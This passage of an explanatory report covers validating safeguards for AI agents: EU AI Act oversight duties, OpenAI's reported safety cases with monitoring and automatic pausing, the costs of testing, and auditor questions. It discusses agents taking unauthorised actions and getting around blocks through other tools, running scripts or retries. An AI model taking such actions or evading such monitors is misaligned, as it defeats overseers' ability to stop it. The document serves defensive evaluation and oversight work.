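Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires a risk-management system for high-risk AI, including testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider defines beforehand. The claim card fits this testing requirement well. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk AI system, override its output and stop it. It also addresses people's tendency to rely too much on automated output, so an approver who accepts every request is weak evidence of oversight.

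Neither article requires separate tests of a detector and the action it triggers. But a provider could hardly cite a detector's AUROC as evidence that people can stop the system.

These duties don't apply yet because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). On 2 December 2027 they will start to apply to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. They wouldn't normally cover an agent that only files documents and books meetings, but they could cover one that also ranks job applicants.

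In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement-learning run with a frontier model. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The proposal covers several parts of the protective chain. The Indian Express reports that it includes live monitoring designed to miss few misaligned actions, and alerts that can reach a person on call and pause the run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese outlet IT之家, reports that the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This removes a common weakness of human escalation, that harm continues because the right person is asleep. IT之家 also reports that several senior managers should review each safety case, and that each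 should be able to veto the run.

The guidelines don't cover deployment. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a broader process. The company evaluates both the model and its safeguards in research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before each new stage. Raj reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case.

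Giving several managers a veto protects against one careless reviewer, but it protects less well against commercial pressure, because they all work for the company that wants to continue. OpenAI says a committee of its foundation's board may oversee decisions, but the process doesn't require an outside body to accept the case. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a later OpenAI proposal that would have companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this.

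An approved case also has to include the conditions for reopening it. When OpenAI tried out a long-running model internally, it saw failures that its existing tests hadn't captured. It paused access, built new tests from those failures and restored limited access. The office firm should decide in advance which incidents would make it switch off its agent, since it will be under pressure to explain away the first one.

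### Is separate validation worth the cost?

Testing five claims need not take five times as much work as testing one, because most of the data can serve several claims. On the office firm's claim card, the 4,000 runs without blocking provide the detection rate, the false-alarm rate, the time of each alarm and the baseline for the outcome. The 4,000 runs with blocking provide the outcome and the side effects. Beyond these, the firm mainly needs to stage attempts to get around the block and repeat runs from states saved at the moment of an alarm.

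The firm can also reuse one test of the probe when comparing interventions, such as blocking a call, asking the user or rolling back the run. It still has to test each intervention, because a good result for blocking doesn't show whether a rollback restores the files.

The threshold and the final test still need separate runs, and the outcome still needs a measure other than the probe's score.

At 20,000 runs a month, a firm that forecasts from detection alone would expect 400 runs with an unauthorised action, but the actual chain leaves 1,200. If the firm skipped testing the intervention, it would have 800 more of these runs a month than it expected, and it could not see the gap from its detection rate.

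Extra checks also add computing and delay in daily use. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the model activity it covers. In the chemical plant, written rules raised GPT-5 nano's token use from 0.9 million to 4.8 million over 20 scenarios. Fees were trivial, at $1.58 for 100 runs across all five configurations. But the average decision took 28 seconds instead of 8, and the validator that simulated the plant took 118. Vyas and Mercangöz paused the plant during these decisions, so the experiment doesn't show whether an answer after two minutes would have come too late.

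The firm doesn't need the same evidence for every action. Shi and DiFranzo recommend stronger checks for actions whose effects are harder to repair. They apply this to classes of action rather than whole agents, because one agent can do both trivial and dangerous things.

| Worst likely result | Example | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | A wrong calendar entry | Recorded runs, a small live trial and a test of the undo function |
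| Costly but repairable | An overwritten shared file | A randomised comparison and a full restore from backup |
| Impossible to undo | A client folder sent outside the firm | Evidence for all five claims, independent graders, staged attacks and a fixed rule outside the model |

Small firms may be unable to afford the work in the last row of the table, but they can still limit what the agent can do. If the office agent has no permission to send client folders outside the firm, the engineers need to test that restriction, but they no longer need to show that a probe can recognise every bad transfer in time. A person then has to make the legitimate transfers.

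### Questions for an auditor

An auditor should ask to see the records behind each answer, including failed tests.

1. How much harm does the firm accept, on which tasks and with which model version?
2. Did the firm fix the alarm threshold before it saw the final results, and what share of bad runs does the detector miss at that threshold?
3. How much time remains between the alarm and the harm, after allowing for the time a person takes to respond?
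4. In what share of correctly flagged runs does the action prevent the harm? Did the firm carry out the action to measure this, or only replay recordings?
5. Can the agent reach the same result through another tool, a script that is already running or a later attempt?
6. Who judges the outcome, and what can they see that the detector can't?
7. How often does the second safeguard work on the runs that the first one misses?
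8. What happens when the monitor or the stop service fails, and when did someone last switch it off to check?
9. Which changes can the firm undo after a bad run, and when did it last practise undoing them?
10. How much permitted work does the intervention stop or delay?
11. Which test result would have led the firm to reject the intervention, and did it write this down beforehand?
12. What has changed since the tests, and who can withdraw approval if the old evidence no longer applies?
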